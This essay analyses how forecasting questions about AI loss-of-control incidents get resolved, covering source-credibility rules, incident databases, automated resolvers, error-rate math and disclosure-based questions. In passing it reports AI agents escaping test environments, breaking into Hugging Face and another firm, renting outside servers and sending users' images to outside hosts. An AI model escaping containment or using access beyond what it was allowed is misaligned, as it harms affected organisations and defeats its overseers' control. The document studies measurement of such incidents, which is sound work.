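The Metaculus FAQ defines "credible source", so question writers can use the phrase without defining it themselves. The site's related rule for recording predictions by public figures gives an idea of the standard. Metaculus accepts news sources that "have authority and are known to be accurate", and prefers the original source when several outlets carry the same statement.

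Metaculus administrators, who alone can resolve questions, still have to decide whether a particular article qualifies. If the reports conflict or don't cover the point, they can resolve the question as "Ambiguous", and nobody's forecast is scored. Under the default policy in Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, a question tracks the "true answer" unless its author stresses otherwise. A question that mentions credible reports is therefore normally about the event, and a report that turns out to be false shouldn't settle it. If the question asks whether outlets *will report* an event, its author has arguably stressed that the reporting is what counts.

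Administrators can also change a resolution that was wrong given the information available at the time. This would cover a case where a resolver missed the passage about cryptocurrency mining in the ROME paper. It may not cover an incident a company kept secret until after the deadline, since no resolver could have known about it.

Many markets on Polymarket instead rely on "a consensus of credible reporting", which Polymarket Guide's *A Consensus of Credible Reporting* describes as agreement among several reputable, independent outlets. Markets use it when their rules name no source, or when official statements are late or incomplete, as they usually are after a loss of control. The guide counts the Associated Press, Reuters, Bloomberg and The New York Times as credible and excludes the Daily Mail, the New York Post and the aggregator Breaking911. No number of weak sources can outweigh one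 credible report, and credible outlets' silence on a rumour doesn't confirm it.

For doubtful cases, the guide recommends charts that rate outlets for accuracy and political bias. These are a poor fit for AI incidents because a newspaper with an excellent rating can still misunderstand a technical report about agents. The charts also don't help with groups like METR, which are not news outlets.

### Ten articles can be one source

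Agreement between outlets is strong evidence only if they gathered the facts separately. Suppose each of ten outlets has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting a particular break-in. If they work independently, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rewrite the same company post, the chance is still 10%, so the nine extra articles add no evidence.

The Polymarket Guide likewise doesn't count several articles as corroboration if they repeat one CNN report without new sourcing. But a single report from Reuters or the Associated Press may be enough if it is clear, direct and uncontested. That is reasonable when the agency did its own reporting, but when it is summarising a company's blog post, the company is still the only source, however many newspapers print the agency's story.

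The coverage of the Hugging Face intrusion shows how few separate sources a large story can have. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, an entry in a public, human-edited database, lists 12 reports. Three are statements by Hugging Face or OpenAI. Articles from The Atlantic, The Guardian and Wired open by attributing their news to OpenAI. Reuters added an executive's statement that the agent had also compromised a customer of Modal Labs. The New York Times' story about agents trying to fool a robot detector also appears to share a source with a technical report by researchers at Parse, a start-up, since the story describes such a report.

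Parse reconstructed the attack from traces the agents had left behind and published its report on September 25, 66 days after OpenAI's announcement. Until then, outside investigators had worked from transcripts OpenAI gave them. A resolver who insisted in July on two independent sources for OpenAI's role would have had to wait, even though dozens of outlets had covered the story. Waiting would have been excessive only because OpenAI had admitted its part.

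Anonymous sources are harder to count. Two newspapers that each cite "people familiar with the matter" may have spoken to the same person, and neither will tell the resolver whether they did. The Financial Times cited four people for its account of Amazon's Kiro agent, and Amazon disputes that account. The four may have witnessed the events themselves or only read the same internal memo. If a question requires "two independent reports", the resolver can't check that condition in such a case unless at least one report rests on something public, such as a document or a named witness.

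### False and overstated accounts

A well-known false report of an AI attacking its operator dates from 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that won points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone "killed" its operator because the operator kept stopping it from striking. News outlets around the world repeated the story in early June. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment.

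For a day or two, this report would have met a fairly demanding standard, because respectable outlets accurately quoted a named, serving officer who spoke publicly about his own field. However, all the articles relied on one talk, and nobody else had seen the simulation. A question settled by first reports would have resolved YES and then needed a correction. Even if the story had been true, it described a simulation, which a resolver who read only the headlines could have missed.

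A second kind of error arises when others copy a careful report inaccurately. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism examined the AI-generated news timelines that Polymarket shows beside its markets. *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) presents the results and describes a May 23 entry claiming that the Financial Times had reported a deal between the United States and Iran. The newspaper had actually reported that the two countries were "edging closer" to an agreement, and President Trump put the odds at 50/50. The entry linked to Pravda Trump, a site in a pro-Russian influence network. The site had changed the story to report a finished deal, and Polymarket's summary credited that version to the Financial Times.

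The researchers covered 152 markets with at least $1 million at stake and more than 65,000 timeline entries. They sent the Associated Press 353 links that carried its name, and a spokesperson confirmed that none was a real AP story. These numbers don't give an error rate, because they cover only one kind of fake citation and the errors were concentrated in election markets. Polymarket states on its page that the summaries play no part in how a market resolves, but traders read them, and a resolver in a hurry might too.

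The markets' social media accounts have the same problem. According to Axios' *Prediction markets have a fake news problem*, Polymarket's X account claimed that Iran's government had "lost control" of Tehran during a communications blackout, when independent reporting was almost impossible. Polymarket also posted a misleading claim that deportations would cost Minnesota a seat in Congress, and deleted it only after the US Department of Homeland Security had amplified it. A resolver who found the department's post first could have mistaken it for official confirmation. A spokesperson for Kalshi, a rival market that also had to delete a false post, told Axios that on rare occasions the company relies on inaccurate sources when moving fast.

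None of these posts would count as credible reporting under a sensible reading of the rules. Reputable outlets more often exaggerate a real event than invent one. Since traders argued over whether Ukraine's president had worn a "suit" or a suit jacket, the Polymarket Guide has given little weight to headlines that their articles don't support. A question about loss of control should likewise give little weight to "rogue" or "escaped" in a headline unless the article supports the word.

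### Incident databases

Incident databases don't always avoid these problems. They are convenient, because their staff or software have already read the news, but they vary widely and some are no more reliable than a headline. The $100 million market on Manifold accepts "incident databases" as evidence without naming one.

The OECD's incident monitor uses software to collect news stories and write an entry for each incident. It has at least three entries for the Hugging Face intrusion. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* dates the attack to July 22, the day after OpenAI's announcement and nine days after the attack ended. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* gives the correct dates, July 11 to 13. A third entry classed the attack as a disruption of critical infrastructure.

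The software probably mistook an article's publication date for the date of the event. If a question asked whether an AI would break into another company's systems between July 15 and July 31, the first entry would support a YES but the second would not. A question about the number of incidents in July could count one attack three times. The OECD's ROME entry had similar problems with its date and reasoning, so the error isn't isolated. The monitor is useful for finding articles, but a resolver should then read them.

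The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the intrusion, with a named editor. The editor dates it to July 11 and explains that this is inferred from Hugging Face's account, which put it on a weekend. Separate notes give dates for the earlier and later steps, from the escape in early July to Parse's report in September, and mark some of the agents' attempted actions as unconfirmed. Unlike the OECD's entries, this one shows a resolver how firm each fact is.

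Even a well-edited entry isn't independent evidence, since the editor works from the same 12 reports as everyone else. An incident normally needs a report from outside the database before it gets an entry, so the database won't normally list an event the press never learns of. What counts as one incident is also a matter of judgement. Another entry covers OpenAI agents that reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside hosts in 53 instances, and a question with a threshold of 50 incidents could resolve yes or no depending on whether that entry counts as one incident or 53.

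### Automated resolvers

Some platforms and researchers now have software do the search. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote 1,499 questions about events due by the end of December 2025, and other language models resolved them in January. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web separately. They disagreed on 131 questions, which went to a fourth agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It overruled the Gemini majority on about a quarter of them.

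An expert forecaster then checked 100 randomly chosen answers and found four errors. The software answered YES once when the answer was NO, NO once when it was YES, and twice gave an answer when the question should have been annulled. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, close to the 15 minutes that Metaculus allows its administrators, so the software could save a good deal of work.

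The same accuracy is unlikely on questions about loss of control. The researchers' system drafted 14,073 questions and kept about one in nine. Among other tests, a checking agent had to answer "very certainly yes" when asked whether software could resolve the question. Most questions about what an AI agent did on a private server would presumably have failed that test. The researchers sorted the remaining questions into 12 topics, none of which was AI.

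The software also made mistakes when it found no reports of an event. Bosse and colleagues point out that silence is good evidence that a very visible event, such as a US attack on Greenland, hasn't happened, but poor evidence that an obscure one hasn't. One question asked whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because a lack of search results didn't mean that nothing had been added. A resolver could at least have checked that list, but there is no public list of what agents have done inside their developers' networks.

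Current agents also struggle to extract details from long PDFs, and the ROME passage was around page 15 of one. The Gemini agents tended to accept the short extracts on search pages without checking whether the question allowed the source. An extract like Polymarket's, which credited a Trump claim from Pravda to the Financial Times, could well have fooled them. Opus 4.5 was more careful. On a question about government grants, it either recognised that it couldn't verify the answer or looked up archived copies of the page, while Gemini 3 Pro checked only the current page.

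*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) went further to avoid errors. It tested how well language models can break a forecasting question into smaller ones, called cruxes. The cruxes were resolved automatically by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a news search tool, which was instructed to "Prefer precision over recall." For a YES, precision is the share of YES answers that are right. Recall is the share of true events that get a YES, which is the same as a trigger's sensitivity.

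The evidence must match the criteria without interpretation and include an exact time. It must come from a high-quality source or from several sources that agree. The resolver must also confirm that no earlier event in the period would have qualified. If any doubt remains, it must mark the crux as unresolvable. The researchers checked about 20 cruxes from each of eight models by hand and agreed with the resolver on both the answer and its date 92.6% of the time.

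These rules would have been hard to apply in the summer of 2026. Suppose a question had asked whether an AI agent would get out of its test environment that year. On July 31, the resolver would have had OpenAI's announcement, which never plainly stated that nobody intended the attack. The resolver would have had to infer this, which the rules forbid. The resolver also couldn't have confirmed that this was the first case, because OpenAI had not yet revealed that some of its agents had reached the internet in May. The ROME paper gives no date for its events and would have failed the rules for that reason alone.

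### What happens to an event that nobody reports

If nobody ever hears about Calder's agent, the one that rented outside servers for nine days, the question could be marked unresolvable or resolved NO, but not YES. Under the rules of Dai and colleagues, the resolver should mark a question as unresolvable if the event is "missing, unavailable, or not reported", and enter NO if the condition was never met. From outside, an unreported event looks the same as one that never happened.

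In a sample of 50 cruxes that the resolver couldn't settle, 16 had answers that nobody could reliably observe. One asked whether at least two women would appear on the covers of TIME magazine in a certain period. Two covers are enough for a YES, but a NO requires checking every cover from that period. Forecasts about loss of control have the same imbalance, because a NO requires ruling out every possible incident.

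The rule for handling silence changes the probability forecasters should give. Suppose there are 100 questions like the one about Calder, each about a different company. The event happens in 20 of them, and the press reports eight of those by the deadline. There are no false reports. Forecasters can't tell the cases apart, so they give every question the same probability.

| Rule | YES | NO | Not scored | Forecast with the best expected score |
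|---|---|---|---|---|
| The resolver knows the truth | 20 | 80 | 0 | 20% |
| Silence counts as NO | 8 | 92 | 0 | 8% |
| Silence makes the question unresolvable | 8 | 0 | 92 | 100% |

The last row follows from the scoring, although it looks absurd. A forecaster loses nothing on a question that is never scored, so she should answer as if a report were certain. In practice, a few questions would end in a provable NO, perhaps because a company had switched off its agents before the question opened. If ten did, the best answer would be 8 out of 18, or 44%, still more than double the true rate.

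Metaculus warns against questions with no clear way to resolve NO, because they can realistically end only in YES or an annulment, which gives forecasters a bad incentive. It sometimes allows questions whose burden of proof favours NO, provided that both answers have a clear route. Dai and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring an unresolvable crux as zero, but that works only because they are grading the question's writer. For forecasts of loss of control, it is better to count silence as NO, even though 12 of the 92 NOs in the example would then be wrong.

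## How far can each trigger's errors move a forecast?

The last example, in which the correct forecast for an event with a 20% chance was 8%, left out false reports. To include them, let p be the probability that the event happens, s the trigger's sensitivity, and f its false-positive rate, meaning the chance that the question resolves YES when the event didn't happen.

A question can reach YES in two ways. Either the event happens and the trigger fires, with probability ps, or the event doesn't happen and the question resolves YES anyway, with probability (1 − p)f. The probability of a YES is therefore:

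q = ps + (1 − p)f

Nobody has measured s or f for loss of control, so the values in this table are only illustrative. The event has a 30% chance in every row.

| Trigger | s | f | q | Chance that a YES is true | Chance that the event occurred despite a NO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer acknowledgment | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.157 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| Official finding | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
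| Credible reporting | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.296 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The press's sensitivity of 0.80 is a high estimate, since much of the coverage in 2026 followed a company's own statement. If the sensitivity were 0.55, q would fall to 0.221.

q is an average of s and f, so it always lies between them. A forecaster certain that the event will happen should still put only 15% on the official version of the question.

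### What it costs to forecast the event itself

Suppose a forecaster reports r on a question that resolves YES with probability q. Her expected Brier penalty is q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r², which can be rearranged as:

q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

She can't change the first term. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) shows with simulations that even a forecaster who knows the exact probability has an expected penalty above zero. The second term is zero if she reports q, but it adds (p − q)² to her expected penalty if she reports p.

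Under the developer version, a forecaster who ignored the trigger would add (0.30 − 0.157)², or about 0.020, to an unavoidable expected penalty of 0.132. Under the official version, she would add 0.063 to an unavoidable 0.046, more than doubling her expected penalty. A rival who knew less about AI but had read the resolution criteria could easily score better than her.

The press version barely moves her forecast, because its errors nearly cancel. In 100 such questions, the press would miss an average of six events and report 5.6 that didn't happen, so about 12% of the questions would still resolve incorrectly. The errors cancel exactly only when p = f/(1 − s + f), which is about 0.29 for the press values. At p = 0.02, q is 0.094, nearly five times the probability of the event.

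### What a YES or a NO is worth

For a reader who sees only the resolution, the probability that the event occurred is ps/q after a YES and p(1 − s)/(1 − q) after a NO. Medicine uses equivalent formulas to decide how much to trust a test result, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* derives them from the test's error rates and the prevalence of the disease.

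Rare events make a YES much less reliable. In 1,000 questions about events with a 2% chance, 20 events happen. With the same error rates, the results would be:

| Trigger | True YES | False YES | Chance that a YES is true | Chance that the event occurred despite a NO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer acknowledgment | 10 | 9.8 | 0.51 | 0.010 |
| Official finding | 3 | 4.9 | 0.38 | 0.017 |
| Credible reporting | 16 | 78.4 | 0.17 | 0.004 |

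The developer version shows why a well-calibrated forecast isn't enough. Its q is 0.0198, almost exactly p, yet half of its YES resolutions are wrong. The press version is wrong 82 times in 1,000, while always entering NO would be wrong only 20 times. A question about a very rare and serious event therefore needs a trigger with a very low false-positive rate, even if the trigger is somewhat less sensitive as a result.

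A YES multiplies the odds that the event happened by s/f, which is 50 for the developer, 30 for the official finding and 10 for the press. The official finding has a lower ratio than the developer's admission here, although its false-positive rate is half as high, because it catches so few true events. That ranking depends on the official f, which nobody knows. If it were 0.001 instead of 0.005, the chance that an official YES is true would rise from 0.38 to 0.75.

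A NO multiplies the odds by (1 − s)/(1 − f), which is about 0.51 for the developer, 0.85 for the official finding and 0.22 for the press. So an official NO should hardly change anyone's estimate.

### From a forecast back to the event

Policymakers who consult a forecast usually care about p, while an honest forecast gives them q. Solving the first formula for p gives:

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978, and use it to correct surveys that rely on imperfect tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate study that compared the rapid test with a more accurate one, the rapid test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false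 positive among 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the group of 32 uninfected people, which is too small to estimate the false-positive rate precisely.

That survey had a validation study, but a reader of a loss-of-control forecast has to guess s and f, and the answer depends heavily on the guess. All the rows below start from the same forecast, q = 0.157.

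| Assumed s | Assumed f | Implied p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 0.15 | 0.01 | 1.05, which is impossible |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

If two developers' questions both stood at 15.7%, the implied probability of losing control of an agent would be 30% for a company that disclosed half of its incidents and 51% for one that disclosed 30% of them. A reader who took the equal forecasts to mean equal risk would miss that the more secretive company was more likely to lose control.

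The formula also magnifies noise in the forecast. A one-point change in q moves the implied p by 1/(s − f) points, which is 1.4 for press reporting, 2.0 for the developer's admission and 6.9 for the official finding. If the price of the official-finding version rose from 4.9% to 5.9%, perhaps because of a single bet, the implied probability would rise from 30% to 37%.

Uncertainty about s causes much less trouble for the forecaster than for the reader. If she thinks s is equally likely to be 0.30 or 0.70, and has no reason to link it to p, she can use the average, 0.50, and report 0.157 as before. A reader trying to recover p from that forecast gets 0.51 if s is 0.30 and 0.21 if s is 0.70.

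Impossible answers are useful because, as Edwards and colleagues point out, they rule out certain combinations of s and f. The MIT question about access to high-risk systems requires an official body's findings, and its forecast stood at 60% in February 2026. No forecast above s can be right, so either the forecasters expected the official trigger to have a sensitivity of at least 0.60 by 2045, four times the illustrative value, or they were forecasting the event and ignoring the criteria. If they did expect that sensitivity, they may have thought two decades would be long enough for officials to publish something.

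### Correcting the scores instead

A platform could make the correction itself, so that forecasters could report p. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) describes how to score forecasts against an unreliable outcome whose error rates are known. The ordinary penalty for a report r is B₁ = (1 − r)² if the event happened and B₀ = r² if it didn't. The platform instead applies a penalty of [(1 − f)B₁ − (1 − s)B₀]/(s − f) after a YES and [sB₀ − fB₁]/(s − f) after a NO. On average, the forecaster receives the same penalty as if the resolver had known the truth.

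On the developer version, a forecast of 0.30 gets a penalty of about 0.90 after a YES and 0.08 after a NO. The expected penalty is 0.21, the same as if the forecast were scored against the truth. On the official version, the penalty after a YES is about 2.8, although an ordinary Brier penalty can't exceed 1. The correction is right on average, but a few lucky or unlucky resolutions would dominate a forecaster's record.

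The method also needs s and f. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project to forecast whether scientific claims would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. It identifies finding a substitute outcome with known error rates as the remaining challenge, and its solution was to estimate both rates from participants' predictions across many questions. This is less promising for loss of control because the forecasters mostly read the same company posts and news stories, so their agreement may show only that they share a source.

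These corrections also assume that, given what actually happened, the recorded outcome doesn't depend on the forecast. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) notes that a similar correction for weather forecasts breaks down when this assumption fails. The assumption would probably fail here too, because forecasters may expect more trouble at a company that publishes many incidents, and the same openness makes its questions more likely to resolve YES.

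### Several incidents in one window

The model so far treats the event as a single incident, but a question that asks whether any agent will escape can resolve YES if any one of several incidents becomes public. If five incidents happen and each independently has a 0.30 chance of surfacing, the chance that at least one surfaces is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. With the official finding's sensitivity of 0.15, the chance is 0.56. With 80 incidents, roughly the number that California's complaint attributes to OpenAI, even a sensitivity of 0.05 for each would give a 0.98 chance that at least one became public.

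The same trigger does badly on counts. If five incidents happen and s = 0.30, a question on whether there will be at least three should resolve YES, but it does so only 16% of the time. With a threshold of five, it would resolve correctly about once in 400 tries. The expected public count is 1.5, so a reader who took it as the true count would miss more than two-thirds of the incidents.

This helps explain the 95% forecast on Metaculus question 16014, which asks about unauthorised access before 2033. The forecast implies 0.37 *reported* incidents a year. If 30% of incidents are reported, the underlying rate would be about 1.2 a year, or ten incidents over the period.

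But incidents don't surface independently. Suppose all five happen at one company, which has a 30% chance of being the kind that publishes everything and otherwise publishes nothing. The chance that at least one surfaces is then 0.30, not 0.83. Disclosure can also spread between companies. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face intrusion, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. For real questions, the chance probably lies somewhere between 0.30 and 0.83.

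False alarms also accumulate. If 20 unfounded rumours circulate during the window and each has a 1% chance of fooling the resolver, the chance of a false YES is 18%. An "at least one" question can therefore use a trigger that misses many incidents, as long as it is very rarely fooled.

### Time left before the deadline

Sensitivity grows with the time between the event and the deadline. A simple way to model this is to suppose that developers eventually disclose half of all events, and that half of those disclosures come within 70 days, roughly the median lag in Manifold Security's list. An event that happens t days before the deadline then has sensitivity:

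s(t) = 0.50 × (1 − 2^(−t/70))

This gives a sensitivity of 0.25 for an event 70 days before the deadline. If the event is equally likely to happen on any day, the average sensitivity depends on how long the question is open.

| Length of the question | Average s if the evidence must appear by the close | Average s if evidence counts for 180 more days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| 90 days | 0.17 | 0.44 |
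| One year | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Five years | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The forecast on a 90-day question about an event with a 30% chance should therefore be about 6%, not the 16% calculated with a sensitivity of 0.50. Someone who used that sensitivity to convert the 6% back into the event's probability would get 10%. Allowing another 180 days for evidence removes most of the error, but forecasters wait longer for their scores.

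Lags also affect how a forecast should change as the deadline approaches. If a one-year question has 30 days left and nothing has surfaced, a YES under this model is about six times as likely to come from a still-secret incident in the first eleven months as from one that hasn't happened yet. A forecaster at that stage should spend more time looking for signs of concealed incidents than thinking about what agents might do next month.

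The 70-day median may not fit every kind of event. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean reporting delay of 170 days for incidents involving autonomous vehicles and a median delay of one day for deepfakes since 2021. A mean and a median aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the lag for one kind of incident is a poor guide to the lag for another.

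### Where the error rates could come from

To estimate s, researchers need a list of events compiled without relying on the trigger, so that they can count how many of those events the trigger caught. California's records of driverless car collisions come closest to such a list. Companies that test the cars on public roads must report every collision to the state within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies on the press. From 2019 to early 2025, the state recorded at least one collision every month and as many as 22, while the database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, with none in more than half of the months. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.123, and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting didn't produce a significant match.

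This comparison does not estimate s for loss of control. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly totals without matching individual crashes to press reports, and many of the collisions may have been too minor for newspapers to cover. A car crash is also easier for outsiders to see than an agent on a private server. But the comparison does show that a press-based count can reveal little about the complete count, even when incidents happen on public streets.

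Two incomplete lists of incidents can help estimate the total when nobody has a complete one. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses the overlap between several reporting systems to estimate how many fatal incidents none of them recorded. Suppose that developers' statements reveal 40 incidents, victims' own security reports reveal 30, and 12 appear in both. The developers' statements include 12 of the 30 incidents that victims reported, so their sensitivity is about 0.40. If they also include 40% of all incidents, there were about 100, and 42 of them appear on neither list.

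This works only if the lists are independent and cover the same kind of event. A victim's complaint can prompt a developer to speak, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of s too high. Matching entries is also hard. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the OECD's monitor processes news in four-day windows and can split one incident into several entries when articles keep appearing.

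The 698 incidents cited by Bollinger and colleagues could serve as a second list, since they did not come from the news. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, found them among more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X. They argue that databases built on news stories favour emotive events with measurable harm and miss technical ones. But people post about agents they use themselves, and if an agent escapes inside its developer's network, no customer is there to post about it. A sensitivity estimated from these posts therefore wouldn't apply to the cases that matter most.

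Other collections have the same weakness. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic's system cards are the source of 21 cases, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that its counts depend on who publishes and don't estimate how common incidents are.

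A similar problem affects research on securities filings. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures, but it matches them by type of risk. A match shows that a filing disclosed the relevant risk, not that it described the incident, so the comparison doesn't measure the developer trigger. The paper also covers only companies registered with the US securities regulator. This excludes OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registrant except Alphabet.

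The false-positive rate, f, is even harder to estimate, because it requires a list of occasions when nothing happened but the trigger could have fired. According to the Agent Incident Registry, people seldom report controls that hold. One part of f, the rate of the resolver's own errors, has been measured. An expert checked 100 automated resolutions for Bosse and colleagues and found one YES that should have been a NO. If about 70 of the 100 true answers were NO, the resolver's false-positive rate is about 1.4%, though a single error can't give a precise figure. For an event with a 2% chance, adding 1.4 percentage points to the developer's f would cut the chance that a YES is true from 0.51 to 0.30.

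Some questions are also annulled, ending without a YES or NO. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse and colleagues. Annulments wouldn't change the best forecast if they removed YES and NO answers in proportion. On loss of control, they would probably remove a larger share of potential YES answers, because a partly documented incident is easier to dispute than the absence of any reported incident. If a third of the developer version's would-be YES resolutions were annulled, the best forecast would fall from 0.157 to 0.11.

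Mandatory reports could eventually provide the independent list, although GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of the recent incidents by other routes. In September 2026, California's governor asked for advice on extending the state's rules to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations he released on November 18 include broader incident reporting, but they are not law. If the state received such reports and published their dates and types, researchers could see how many of the incidents the companies had also acknowledged, and how quickly.

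An assessor with access to the companies' records could do this sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot that METR tentatively planned to repeat in late 2026. But companies could withdraw without anyone being told and could redact or anonymise what they had shared, so the pilot could not have produced a reliable count.

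Both sources would include only incidents that developers had noticed. If developers notice 60% of events and disclose half of those, researchers using the companies' records would measure a sensitivity of 0.50 when the true figure was 0.30. For a forecast of 15.7%, that mistake alone would lower the implied probability from 51% to 30%.

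## Should the question ask about disclosure instead of the event?

A question writer who asks whether an event will be disclosed doesn't have to guess how many escapes become public. A disclosure question openly asks whether somebody will announce, report or confirm an event, as in "Will OpenAI announce by December 31 that one of its agents broke into another organisation's systems?" The corresponding event question is "Will one of OpenAI's agents break into another organisation's systems by December 31?" If the event question also resolves YES only on an announcement, the best forecast for both is the same q. But a reader who sees 10% beside the event question will probably take it for the chance of a break-in.

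### The case for asking about disclosure

If a question asks whether a company has made a statement, a resolver can check, and NO is the right answer if it hasn't. In the earlier example of 100 companies, counting silence as NO gave 12 wrong answers. If the question had asked whether the press would report an escape, all 12 would have been right, with the same forecasters, resolver and evidence.

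Some people also need to know what will become public. An investor in Alphabet may care about when an escape becomes public, since the share price can't react before then. A legislator who wants to pass an AI bill this session needs public pressure, and an incident that stays secret creates none. But a hospital manager deciding whether to give an agent access to patient records needs to know how likely an escape is, whether or not it becomes public, because a secret escape could harm her patients as much as a reported one.

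Disclosure questions can still cause disputes, even over something as public as a criminal charge. In April, the US charged a soldier who had bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to The Block's *'You're committing crime in broad daylight'* (2026). National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* dates the indictment to August 23. Both could be right if prosecutors charged him first and indicted him later, but a question with a June 30 deadline could have been resolved yes or no, depending on the source, until somebody checked the court record.

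### The case against

Suppose a developer's agents have a 20% chance of escaping in a given year, and the company would announce half of all escapes. The forecast that it will announce an escape that year should be 10%. A year later, more capable agents raise the chance of an escape to 30%, but the company's lawyers have become cautious and it would now announce only a quarter of them. The forecast should fall to 7.5%. Anyone who read the forecast as a measure of danger would think the company had become safer, when the risk of an escape had risen by half.

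A law that made companies publish incidents would have the opposite effect. If the chance of an escape stayed at 20% but companies announced 90% of escapes instead of 50%, the forecast would rise from 10% to 18% without any change in the agents. The laws due to take effect in January 2027 would change the forecast less, because they keep the reports secret.

Forecasts can rank companies in the wrong order for the same reason. If a company has a 20% chance of an escape and announces 80% of escapes, the forecast of an announced escape should be 16%. For a company with a 40% chance that announces 20%, it should be 8%, so the company twice as likely to have an escape would get half the forecast. If customers or insurers relied on such a ranking, the easiest way for a company to improve its position would be to publish less.

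Companies already have reasons not to be open. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, while investigating the Hugging Face intrusion, they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They stood by their conclusions but said this concern had affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. A ranking that penalised disclosure would give companies another reason not to be open.

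### Will a lab announce that somebody stole its weights?

Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of* resolves YES only if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses that it suffered a cyberattack after the market opened and that it believes the attackers stole the weights of at least one of its proprietary models. The price was 41% on May 9, 2026.

One trader bet on NO at about 54% and called the question a "triple hurdle" because a cyberattack had to succeed, the attackers had to take the weights specifically, and the lab had to announce it. The trader put the chance of a YES at about 25%.

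The first two hurdles overlap, because stealing weights successfully already includes taking them. Multiplying their probabilities as written would count the same difficulty twice, so the first hurdle should be only that attackers steal some data from one of the labs. The third hurdle has two steps, because a lab has to notice a theft before it can announce it. Banerjee argues in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* that a state that stole a model would be unlikely to release it, since being found out would harm it diplomatically. If it did release the model or sell access to it, the developer could easily recognise the model. A thief who kept the model private would leave the developer with little evidence beyond its own logs.

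The chance of a YES is then a product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

P(YES) = P(data stolen) × P(weights included) × P(lab notices) × P(lab announces before 2027)

The trader gave no figures for the separate steps. With invented values of 0.80, 0.25, 0.60 and 0.50, the product is 0.06, far below the market price. To justify buying at 41%, even if a theft of data were certain, the other three values would have to be something like 0.60, 0.85 and 0.80.

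The table shows the chance of a theft implied by the market price, the trader's 25% and a second trader's estimate of 18%.

| Forecast | Implied chance of theft if labs notice and announce 30% of thefts | If they notice and announce 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 1.37, which is impossible | 0.68 |
| 25% | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 18% | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Even the two sceptical forecasts look high if labs would announce only 30% of thefts. But "theft" here includes any since the market opened about two and a half years earlier, so someone may already have stolen weights without the public knowing.

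Multiplying steps can also give too low an answer if a forecaster forgets that each probability depends on the earlier steps. A lab that had noticed a theft of its weights would probably have called in outside investigators and told officials, so its secret would be harder to keep than most. The 0.50 for the last step may therefore be too low, and changing it to 0.80 raises the product to about 0.10. The market would also resolve YES if a lab announced a theft that it wrongly believed had happened, which might add another percentage point.

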